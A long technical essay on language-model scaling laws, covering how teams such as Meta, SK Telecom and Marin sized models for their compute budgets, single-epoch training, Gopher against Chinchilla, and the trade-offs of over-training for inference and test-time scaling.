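Meta extrapolated the fitted law to the 3.8 × 10^25 operations available for its largest model, which gave an estimated optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. It trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 tokens per parameter. The loss curves at each budget became flatter as compute grew, so Meta expected a small departure from the optimum to have little effect on performance.

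The extrapolation covers a factor of 3,800 in compute, and over that range the third decimal place of the exponent matters. With the constants above, the formula gives about 15.8 trillion tokens at the final budget, but rounding the exponent to 0.53 lowers this to about 10.5 trillion.

Czech and colleagues found that this plan overestimated tokens by 60%, so a model of more than 600 billion parameters would have used the same compute better. They estimate that the error wasted 6.5% of the budget, or between $412,000 and $2.9 million. Most of this waste comes from the design of the experiments. When they simulated runs on a Llama-like loss surface with model sizes that drifted away from the optimum as budgets grew, the waste was only 0.2%.

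A 6.5% loss is small compared with the risks of a run this size, and a 600-billion-parameter model would have been harder to train and serve. Meta's plan was good enough, even though its estimate of the best model size was off by half.

Meta also wanted to predict benchmark scores, since loss alone doesn't show how useful a model will be. It first related compute to the probability that the small models gave to correct benchmark answers. It then related that probability to accuracy, adding results from the older Llama 2 models to cover higher scores. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the forecast slightly underestimated the final model's accuracy.

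### Two plans from 2026

SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives one of the most explicit recent budgets. The Korean telecom company had about 75 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips, as part of a government program to develop Korean AI models. It assumed 3.84 × 10^14 operations per second per chip:

1,024 × 75 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.84 × 10^14 ≈ 2.55 × 10^24 operations

Under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, this budget would train a dense model of about 146 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. SK Telecom instead built a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. The company wrote that it prioritized fast inference and knowledge capacity over strict compute-optimality.

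A.X K1 trained on 10 trillion tokens, about 300 per active parameter but only 19 per total parameter. The second ratio is close to the 20-token rule only by coincidence. Using all 519 billion parameters in 6ND would give 3.1 × 10^25 operations, 12 times the compute the company had. Using only active parameters gives 2.0 × 10^24 operations, which leaves about a fifth of the budget for everything else.

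SK Telecom also used its compute estimate to choose optimizer settings. For that amount of compute, published formulas for mixture-of-experts models gave a maximum learning rate of 2.1 × 10^−4 and batches of about 54 million tokens. The company used that learning rate but raised the batch to 64 million tokens for speed, and later to about 75 million when it got 1,536 chips. An error in the compute budget therefore also affects the optimizer settings, but the exponents in the formulas are so small that a factor-of-two error changes the learning rate by only about 10%.

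The other plan tests how far a scaling law can be trusted. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, built a suite of models called Delphi from a recipe that maps each compute budget to a model size and settings. Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes the method. The team fitted a law to small runs and registered a forecast of the final loss for the largest run (25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens) before training it. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

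The model on the card has about one training token per parameter and is deliberately about four times larger than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends for its compute. Runs like this provide data for fitting the law to models larger than the compute-optimal size. The successful forecast was for a run with 24 tokens per parameter, so it supports using the law to size compute-optimal models but gives much weaker support for using it to set a convergence budget.

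The table compares five runs on the same scale. The last two columns use Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, and the last also uses a 2% tolerance. Kaplan and colleagues' convergence ratio is their C/C_opt divided by 12.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | C/C_opt, Kaplan and colleagues | C/C_opt, Besiroglu and colleagues | C/C_conv, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest PAGnol | 1.5 billion | 21 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0.005 |
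| BLOOM, as planned | 176 billion | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 39 | 84 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| A.X K1 | 33 billion active | 300 | 136 | 16 | 1.1 |
| Largest Delphi | 25 billion | 24 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 0.07 |

The A.X K1 row is only approximate because both laws were fitted to dense models. The Llama 3 row shows why the convergence ratio is a poor planning target for very large models. Meta aimed for the compute-optimal point with Llama 3 and, by these constants, still ended within 2% of the converged loss.

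### The procedure

The steps below combine what these teams did. The example is a team with 256 chips for 30 days.

1. **Work out the compute.** Multiply the number of chips by the seconds available and by the speed each chip will sustain, measured on a similar job. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the example team has 2.65 × 10^23 operations.

2. **Hold some back.** BigScience kept spare machines and a margin of about 7%. *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes a 50-billion-parameter model for finance, reports a reserve of about 30% for failures and restarts. With 20% held back, the example team has 2.1 × 10^23 operations.

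3. **Choose a law.** The best one is fitted to small runs on the team's own text and tokenizer, with sizes on both sides of the expected optimum at every budget. A team without such runs can use a published law, but should take both budgets from the same one and keep every decimal of the constants.

4. **Calculate the best size.** If the law gives k tokens per parameter, then N = √(C/6k) and D = k × N. With k = 20, the example team gets 42 billion parameters and 840 billion tokens.

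5. **Compare D with the text available.** If the corpus is smaller, the largest model that can see all of it once has N = C/(6 × corpus size). Bloomberg chose its size this way, because its 700 billion tokens were too few for a compute-optimal run with its whole budget.

6. **Apply the other limits.** Memory, serving cost and the speed of particular layouts may all change N. Recalculate D = C/(6N) afterwards. If the example model has to fit on a single small server and can have only 8 billion parameters, it can train on 4.4 trillion tokens.

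7. **Calculate both ratios, and write the tolerance next to the second.** With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the 8-billion-parameter model has a C/C_opt of 27 and a C/C_conv of 0.55 at 2%. It is far past its compute-optimal point and about halfway to the convergence budget.

8. **Repeat with a second law.** Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give 13 and 0.03 for the same run. Both laws agree that the model is heavily over-trained, so a decision that rests on the first ratio is fairly safe. They disagree completely about convergence, so a decision that rests on the second needs longer test runs first.

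9. **Write down the predicted loss before training starts.** Compare it with the final loss, as Marin did. During the run, compare against the loss curves of smaller runs with the same schedule.

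## When does one pass over the data under-train a larger model?

Teams usually train every model in a family on the same text, as PAGnol's developers did with their 32 billion French tokens. One pass over that text can be compute-optimal for only one model size, and it under-trains larger models and over-trains smaller ones.

### The single-pass rule

Suppose the compute-optimal ratio is k tokens per parameter. One pass over a corpus of U tokens is then compute-optimal for a model with

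N_U = U / k

parameters. A model of some other size N uses 6 × N × U operations in that pass, while its compute-optimal budget is 6 × k × N². Dividing one by the other gives

C/C_opt = U / (k × N) = N_U / N

so a model ten times larger than N_U gets a tenth of its budget.

With 300 billion tokens and a compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over the data is compute-optimal for a model with N_U = 15 billion parameters. One pass gives a 1.5-billion-parameter model ten times its compute-optimal budget and a 150-billion-parameter model a tenth of its budget. If the true ratio is 10, the low end of the recent estimates, N_U doubles to 30 billion.

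N_U is far larger under Kaplan and colleagues' law, because their compute-optimal number of tokens grows so slowly with model size. Their paper has two formulas for this number, which differ by a factor of nearly two. A budget of 300 billion tokens is compute-optimal for a model with about 370 billion parameters by one formula and about 1.5 trillion by the other.

### Where the practice came from

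*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) reports that OpenAI's first GPT model trained on its corpus 100 times and Google's BERT 40 times. Komatsuzaki argued that this wasted compute, because web text is cheap to collect and training is expensive. The paper proposed collecting enough text that no sample repeats and removing regularization (techniques such as dropout that discourage a model from memorizing its training data).

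Komatsuzaki trained a model with 45 million parameters for 65,000 steps, either ten times over 45 million tokens or once over 450 million. The single-pass run matched the best loss of the ten-pass run after 20,000 steps, a 3.3-fold speedup. The speedup was also 3.3-fold for a model with 128 million parameters, and 1.9-fold for one with 18 million. Single-pass training did not overfit, and dropout only slowed it down.

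Komatsuzaki also asked how large the model should be. Comparing the three sizes at equal compute gave an efficient range of 1.8 to 11.5 tokens per parameter, with a geometric mean of about 5. A constant ratio means that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues reached the same conclusion three years later, with a ratio four times as high. The figure of 5 is rough. The tokens were whole words, so it corresponds to about 7 ordinary tokens per parameter, and embeddings made up more than half of the 45-million-parameter model.

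A year later, OpenAI used single-epoch training on a much larger scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the GPT-3 family, eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI followed Kaplan and colleagues' law and deliberately trained larger models on fewer tokens than was typical. The 2.7-billion-parameter model took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with an eighth of the parameters, so RoBERTa-Large must have processed about eight times as many tokens.

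GPT-3's training run did not make exactly one pass over its corpus of about 500 billion tokens. OpenAI sampled the parts it considered better more often, so the run covered 44% of the filtered web crawl but went over Wikipedia 3.4 times. OpenAI accepted a little overfitting in exchange for better text.

Other developers increased model size but kept the token count about the same. Hoffmann and colleagues list Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion), both trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), trained on 270 billion. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes four smaller models, with 564 million to 7.5 billion parameters, each trained on up to 500 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, N_U for that budget is 25 billion parameters, so all four are over-trained. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* cites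 Komatsuzaki and GPT-3 for the practice of training for one epoch, and names Galactica, which trained for 4.25 epochs, as an exception.

### GPT-3 under two laws

The table gives C/C_opt for the eight GPT-3 models. The third column uses the formula for Kaplan and colleagues' compute-optimal budget from earlier sections.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | C/C_opt, Kaplan and colleagues | C/C_opt, 20 tokens per parameter |
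|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2,400 | 32 | 120 |
| 350 million | 857 | 22 | 43 |
| 760 million | 395 | 17 | 20 |
| 1.3 billion | 231 | 14 | 12 |
| 2.7 billion | 111 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 45 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 13 billion | 23 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 175 billion | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.09 |

Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, the whole family is over-trained. Their two formulas give compute-optimal runs of about 140 billion and 230 billion tokens for the largest model, so its 300 billion tokens were between 1.3 and 2.2 times the optimum. Hoffmann and colleagues' table gives a budget of 3.7 trillion tokens, of which the same run is 8%. Even Komatsuzaki's ratio of 5 gives about 900 billion.

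The 13-billion-parameter model, which got much less attention, was almost exactly compute-optimal by the 20-token rule.

OpenAI could have used GPT-3's compute slightly better without collecting more text. The same compute would have trained a model of about 105 billion parameters for one pass over all 500 billion tokens. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, that model's loss would be 0.011 nats lower than GPT-3's. The best split of the compute, 53 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens, would lower the loss by 0.016 nats. Komatsuzaki's rule of five tokens per parameter already gave nearly the same split as the single pass, about 102 billion parameters and 510 billion tokens. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, which OpenAI followed, the best model was even larger than GPT-3.

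### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the disagreement directly by training Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on almost five times as many tokens. Gopher was trained on about 1 token per parameter, which is 5% of its compute-optimal budget by their table. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The two runs used nearly the same compute, though Chinchilla's used about 17% more by the 6ND rule.

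| Test | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, average over 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, factual recall | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | 43.7% | 66.7% |
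| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It did worse on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also had a lower loss on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text. Chinchilla beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most tests too, although that model has 7.6 times as many parameters and used about 1.5 times as much compute. However, different developers trained Megatron-Turing NLG on different data.

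The comparison with Gopher has several weaknesses. Chinchilla used a newer optimizer and kept a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training, and that setup clearly beat Gopher's in a test on models with 680 million parameters. Chinchilla's tokenizer and mix of text also differed slightly from Gopher's. Because Chinchilla trained on much more text, it was more likely to have seen some of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on the loss comparisons than on tests such as MMLU.

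A rough calculation suggests that these differences mattered. On the Pile's web text, Chinchilla's loss was 0.024 bits per byte lower, or about 0.07 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues predict a gap of 0.03 nats between the two runs, and the original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues predict 0.05. The newer training setup could explain the rest of the gap, but the law could also be somewhat wrong at this scale.

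Comparing two models also can't locate the optimum. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates for this budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and they chose the top of the range partly because of how much data it would need. A model with 50 or 100 billion parameters might have done as well. The evidence that a smaller model does better is much stronger, because the smaller model also did better in their more closely matched pair of runs at 10^21 operations.

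### A lower loss at a higher price

Gopher performed worse than a model trained with the same compute on far more text, but it probably would have done at least as well as a smaller model trained on the same 300 billion tokens. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, predicted loss includes one term that depends only on the amount of training text and another that shrinks as the model grows. When two models train on the same text, the larger one therefore always has the lower predicted loss, however under-trained it is.

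Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would reach a loss of 2.03 nats, compared with 2.00 for Gopher. A laboratory with only those 300 billion tokens would have been right to train Gopher if it was willing to use four times as much compute.

Under-training a model wastes compute. The next table applies the same constants to five models, each trained for one pass over 300 billion tokens. The last column compares each model's training compute with the least compute needed to reach the same loss with unlimited text.

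| Parameters | Compute (operations) | C/C_opt | Predicted loss (nats) | Compute used, relative to the least possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 9.0 | 2.26 | 1.55 |
| 15 billion | 2.7 × 10^22 | 1.0 | 2.09 | 1.00 |
| 75 billion | 1.35 × 10^23 | 0.22 | 2.03 | 1.24 |
| 150 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 0.11 | 2.01 | 1.55 |
| 1.5 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 0.013 | 1.98 | 5.2 |

Under-training begins just above 15 billion parameters, but a model twice that size uses only 4% more compute than necessary. The waste becomes serious somewhere around 150 billion parameters. The bottom row is the least reliable because that model has only 0.2 tokens per parameter, fewer than any of the runs used to fit these constants.

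The GPT-3 family is evidence for the first half of this argument. All eight models processed the same number of tokens, so the larger ones used more compute only because they had more parameters. Loss still fell roughly as a power law in compute, and scores on most tests rose with size. When Henighan and colleagues plotted these losses against model size, they warned that the largest models hadn't trained to convergence, so any shortfall from the trend for converged models wasn't necessarily meaningful. An under-trained model can be the best in its family and still have a much higher loss than a model of its size could reach.

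### When overfitting gets in the way

The argument above assumes that the model sees fresh text. If the corpus is small enough that the model has to go over it many times, a larger model also has more capacity to memorize it. Kaplan and colleagues measured how much text is enough to prevent this. They trained models of many sizes on subsets of their corpus, always with 10% dropout, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling. To keep the penalty from overfitting within about 0.02, their estimate of the variation between random seeds, a model needs

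D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

tokens, approximately. That is 23 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and about a trillion for a 175-billion-parameter one. A corpus of 300 billion tokens is enough for up to about 32 billion parameters.

It is easy to read this condition as the point where a larger model becomes worse than a smaller one, but it only marks the point where limited text starts to hold the model back noticeably. Kaplan and colleagues' law for training on a limited corpus is

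L = [(N_c/N)^0.74 + D_c/D]^0.103

with N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The predicted loss falls as N grows, whatever D is. With 300 billion tokens, it is 1.66 nats at 175 billion parameters and 1.56 at 1.75 trillion, and it never goes below 1.52. The gains shrink toward zero without changing sign. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models always to do better on the same text, as long as each run stops early.

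Kaplan and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on subsets of different sizes, and each model's held-out loss typically followed the curve for unlimited text for a while before diverging from it. A larger model that keeps training after the curves diverge can end up worse than a smaller one that stopped in time. One pass over fresh text avoids this problem because no passage repeats for the model to memorize. The constant of 5,000 is also uncertain because Kaplan and colleagues used the same dropout for all sizes. With better-tuned regularization, a model might need less text.

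"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also uses this condition to predict that its compute-optimal law will fail by about a trillion parameters. Under that law, the number of tokens used in a single pass grows as about N^0.37, much more slowly than the N^0.74 needed to avoid overfitting. At about a trillion parameters, the predicted loss after one pass is lower than any model could reach with repeated passes over the same text, which is impossible. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter removes the contradiction, since 20 × N is more than 5,000 × N^0.74 for every model above about 1.7 billion parameters.

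### How far a model can grow on a fixed corpus

If text runs short while compute keeps growing, developers could keep training larger models on the same corpus. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how far this could go. The 2024 version of the paper holds the corpus at 300 trillion tokens while the model grows. It puts the usable stock of public human-written text at about 400 trillion tokens, after discarding low-quality text and allowing for some repetition. In its median forecast, the largest training runs reach that stock in 2028.

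Compute-optimal training on 300 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations at 20 tokens per parameter, roughly 700 times the compute of Llama 3 405B. Beyond that point, Villalobos and colleagues find that under-training ever larger models can match up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, but takes two to three orders of magnitude more compute. They think this could sustain slowing progress for three to six years before a final plateau.

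The algebra behind the estimate is short. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, which Villalobos and colleagues also used, give the same gains for any corpus:

| Growth in model size and compute on a fixed corpus | Growth in compute with unlimited text that would give the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.4 times |
| 100 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 34 times |
| Without limit | 56 times |

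The last row equals (1 + β/α)^(1/α + 1/β). At the compute-optimal point, the size penalty is β/α times the training penalty, and an infinitely large model would remove the size penalty without changing the training penalty. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give 51 instead of 56, so this limit is far less sensitive to the fit than the convergence budgets are.

The first tenfold increase in size recovers most of the benefit of having more text. The second is equivalent to only about a threefold increase in compute, and the third to less than a doubling.

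These figures probably overstate the gains for very large models. A model ten times the compute-optimal size has about 2 tokens per parameter, which is within the range of the runs used for the fit. At 100 times the compute-optimal size, it has about 0.2, which is in the range of the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out. The fit is therefore weak evidence about models this under-trained.

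## Why train a model past its compute-optimal budget?

Few developers now under-train their models. In Huang and colleagues' November 2026 survey of 257 base models, the typical model had trained far past its compute-optimal point:

| Models | Median tokens per parameter | Multiple of the 20-token rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, below 1 billion parameters | 6,800 | 340 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 52 |
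| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 | 10 |
| Mixture-of-experts, per active parameter | 1,640 | 82 |

The token counts include repeated text. The survey also leaves out models whose developers keep either number secret, so it is weak evidence about closed models. The last row is the hardest to interpret because the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models.

The ratio of tokens to parameters falls with size because developers train models of very different sizes on similar amounts of text. At these medians, a model with 500 million parameters would train on 3.4 trillion tokens, and one with 50 billion, 100 times larger, would train on 10.5 trillion, about three times as many. Some over-training is therefore a side effect of sharing one corpus across a family of models. But developers also over-train on purpose, because a smaller model trained for longer can match a larger one and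 costs less to run.

### The price of a smaller model

Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so halving its size halves the compute for every token it ever serves. To see what this costs in training, take a compute-optimal model with size penalty P. Its training penalty is (α/β) × P. A model with a fraction x of its parameters has a larger size penalty, P/x^α. To reach the same loss, the smaller model has to make up the difference with a lower training penalty:

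B/D^β = (α/β) × P − (P/x^α − P)

Dividing by the larger model's training penalty and solving for D gives the tokens the smaller model needs, relative to the larger one:

D/D_opt = [1 − (β/α) × (x^−α − 1)]^(−1/β)

Its training compute is x times this ratio. P cancels, so the trade-off is the same at every scale. Kaplan and colleagues' law gives the same expression, with their exponents in place of α and β. Their result that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size need at most 20% more compute follows from this expression.

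The table's middle two columns use the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, and the last column uses Kaplan and colleagues' exponents. All values are relative to the compute-optimal model that reaches the same loss.

| Size | Tokens, refitted constants | Compute, refitted constants | Compute, Kaplan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.26 | 1.4 |
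| 0.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 18 | 4.5 | impossible |
| 0.2 | 70 | 14 | impossible |

Halving the model's size once takes little extra training compute, but halving it again multiplies the compute by another 3.5. With the refitted constants, a model below 15% of the larger model's size can't match its loss with any amount of training. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, the limit is 29%. These limits are the sizes at which the bracketed term in the formula reaches zero.

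Small runs suggest that matching a larger model's loss with a smaller one takes more tokens and compute than the refitted constants imply. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a 271-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.3893 nats on 25 fresh tokens per parameter, near the optimum under their own fitted law. A 134-million-parameter model reached 2.3890 on 400 per parameter. Excluding embeddings, the smaller model had 41% as many parameters as the larger one, and it used 6.6 times as many tokens and 2.7 times as much compute. For a model of that relative size, the formula gives 3.7 times the tokens and 1.5 times the compute.

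This discrepancy probably arises because the law's additive form does not account for Videau and colleagues' finding that extra data helps larger models more. In Huang and colleagues' fits, adding the two penalties made the error about three times larger than letting the scarcer of size and data dominate. If that also holds for larger models, the table underestimates the compute that very small models need.

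### Llama 3 8B, worked through

Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, that is about 90 times the compute-optimal 164 billion, and it leaves the model about 1.6% above its converged loss. The model's limited size adds 0.173 nats to the loss, while its limited training adds only 0.032.

Llama 3 8B has a reducible loss of 0.205 nats. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would have a size penalty of 0.105 and a training penalty of 0.100, which corresponds to about 34 billion parameters and 645 billion training tokens. Training it would take 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23, or 5.5 times as many, but it needs less than a quarter of the compute per token to run.

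The equivalent size depends less on the fit than the compute does. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give an equivalent size of 29 billion parameters and 2.5 times the compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, an 8-billion-parameter model can't match a compute-optimal model larger than about 28 billion parameters, however long it trains.

Educating Silicon, a blog that published a similar equal-loss table from the refitted constants, gives a much higher figure of 10 to 15 times the training compute. It also estimates that Llama 3 70B performs like a compute-optimal model with 260 billion parameters but took about three times the compute to train. Both estimates come from mistakenly looking up a model's tokens per parameter in a column that lists total tokens. Calculating directly from the constants shows that the 70-billion-parameter model matches a compute-optimal model with about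 187 billion parameters and took 1.7 times the compute.

When Meta (2024) announced the first Llama 3 models, it put the compute-optimal training budget for the 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, but reported that both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models kept improving "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens. Meta added that larger models could reach the same performance with less training compute, but that smaller ones are generally preferable because they run more efficiently.

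If "log-linearly" means that each doubling of the text brings the same gain, it doesn't describe the loss in the fitted law, where each doubling lowers the loss by 22% less than the one before. The first doubling past 164 billion tokens lowers it by 0.037 nats, and the last one before 15 trillion lowers it by 0.009. Meta didn't specify whether it meant loss or benchmark scores. If it meant scores, its claim may be compatible with the fitted law, because Sardana and colleagues found that a given decrease in loss improves accuracy more when the loss is already lower.

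Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, drew a stronger conclusion from Meta's announcement. The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"* reports his view that most language models might be nowhere near convergence. By the refitted constants, training Llama 3 8B on 100 times more text would lower its loss by 0.026 nats, from 1.6% to 0.3% above the converged value. It would also take 1.5 quadrillion tokens, nearly four times the stock of usable public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate. Karpathy could be right that strict convergence is 100 times further away, but on this fit Llama 3 8B had already made most of the achievable improvement.

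### How much use pays for the extra training

Llama 3 8B took about 5.9 × 10^23 more operations to train than the equivalent 34-billion-parameter model, but it uses about 5.2 × 10^10 fewer per token when serving. Its total compute for training and inference is therefore lower only after it has served about 11 trillion tokens, which would take about three years at 10 billion tokens a day.

Sardana and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing the size. For a target loss and an expected demand of D_inf tokens over the model's lifetime, they minimize

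6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

which is the compute for training plus the compute for serving. They found no formula for the best N and D and solved for them numerically, but the condition that the best pair satisfies is simple:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β × (1 + D_inf/(3D))

With no inference demand, this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition. The 3 appears because serving a token takes a third as much compute as training on one. If a model will serve three times as many tokens as it trained on, the bracket equals 2, and the best model is small enough that making it 1% larger would lower the loss twice as much as training it on 1% more tokens.

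"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer cuts the total compute by 17%. That figure uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which call for too many training tokens in the 13-billion-parameter run. With the refitted constants, the saving is about 28%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and a demand of 10 trillion tokens, the paper recommends 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, which saves 28% even with the original constants. When demand is much smaller than the training corpus, the best model size and training budget are almost the same as the compute-optimal ones.

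The condition also gives the level of demand that would justify a given model. With the refitted constants, Llama 3 8B is optimal at a lifetime demand of about 190 trillion tokens, far more than the 11 trillion at which it breaks even with the 34-billion-parameter model. If the number of operations were all that mattered, Meta's choice would make sense only for a very large number of users.

But operations are a poor measure of what serving costs. A model generates its answer one token at a time, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory. Sardana and colleagues assume that generation uses about 1% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 50% for training. At equal hardware prices, each generation operation then costs 50 times as much as a training operation, and the demand for which Llama 3 8B is ideal falls to about 4 trillion generated tokens. They also compare a compute-optimal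 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens with the best alternative of equal quality. The compute-optimal model uses only 1.3% more operations but costs 36% more.

All of this assumes that the developer can forecast demand before training starts and that a smaller model of equal quality gets the same amount of use. Sardana and colleagues note that the smaller model may get more use because it responds faster.

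### Do long runs keep paying off?

The equal-loss trade relies on loss continuing to fall at hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, where most scaling studies have no runs. The main evidence that it does comes from Sardana and colleagues, who trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and saw no plateau. They also scored each model on benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, reading, language and symbolic problems. The average score kept rising with training and closely tracked the loss. Results for single categories were noisier, partly because the smaller models did little better than guessing on many tasks.

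Their trend lines of loss against compute were nearly parallel for ratios from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter, as were Gadre and colleagues'. Adding compute at a fixed ratio therefore lowered the loss at a similar rate whether or not the models were over-trained. Training with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter was less efficient.

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They used five small runs to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at 640 tokens per parameter. The same fit, which took about 100 hours on one A100 chip, predicted the loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter just as accurately.

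These results seem to conflict with Sardana and colleagues' finding that laws fitted to runs of ordinary length overestimate the benefit of very long training. The difference may come from which runs each group used to fit its laws. One of Gadre and colleagues' five runs had already trained on 320 tokens per parameter, so their 1.4-billion-parameter test only doubled the longest ratio in the fit. Sardana and colleagues' law with the largest predicted benefit was fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, and they compared it with runs of up to 10,000. It is safer to include at least one heavily over-trained model in the fit, and a tiny one takes little compute to train.

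Benchmark accuracy was harder to predict than loss. Gadre and colleagues used loss to predict the average error over 17 tasks, and their prediction for the over-trained model was within 3.6%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on one of the collections, their prediction was within 0.05%, but it was off by 10.6% when they removed a single 1.4-billion-parameter model from the fit. Predictions for individual tasks were off by as much as 82%. They also tuned their training settings only at 20 tokens per parameter, so the over-trained models might have done better with different settings.

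Llama 3 8B's ratio of about 1,900 tokens per parameter is three times the highest that Gadre and colleagues tested. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) covers that range with 672 runs, on up to 2,200 tokens per parameter and up to 2 trillion tokens. It compares transformers with xLSTM, a recurrent design whose compute per token doesn't grow with context length. For both designs, loss fell with compute at about the same rate at every ratio. One formula fitted the losses well even for heavily over-trained models, and an extra exponent linking the size and training penalties improved the fit. The largest models had 7 billion parameters, so predictions about over-training larger models still rely mostly on extrapolation.

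### Many attempts at the same question

Small models have another advantage when a system can try a question several times. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 2% of the time has a 42% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 27 attempts.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give the developer two budgets, one for training and one for answering. Training takes 6 × N × D operations as before. Answering takes 2 × N × k per token of the answer, so a budget of C_inf allows

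k = C_inf / (2N)

attempts, and a model half the size gets twice as many. One of their two models of performance adds a term to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where G and γ are fitted constants. With both budgets fixed, a larger model gets fewer training tokens and also fewer attempts. At the best size, the benefit of extra parameters has to cover both losses:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

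The new term on the right always pushes the optimum towards a smaller, longer-trained model.

To test this, they added 21 over-trained models to 85 that Porian and colleagues had trained. All had fewer than 1 billion parameters. The table compares models that each used 2.56 × 10^19 operations for training and had 2 × 10^9 operations per answer token. Each score is the percentage of questions with at least one correct attempt.

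| Task | Best over-trained model | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning, synthetic questions | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| SciQ, after fine-tuning | 56.1% (149 million) | 29.0% (901 million) |
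| ARC-Easy, after fine-tuning | 5.6% (149 million) | 1.5% (901 million) |

The over-trained 37-million-parameter model scored higher than the 901-million-parameter model on all eight tasks, though on some of them both scores were close to zero. The budgets explain the size of the gaps. The smaller model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and got 27 attempts, while the larger model got only one.

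Over-training looks better here than it would in many applications. A question counts as solved if any attempt is right, but in practice someone or something has to pick out the right attempt. That is easy for code with tests and hard for an essay, and the answering budget doesn't include it. Some of the models treated as compute-optimal were also under-trained by the usual rule. With this training budget, a 901-million-parameter model gets about 5 tokens per parameter.

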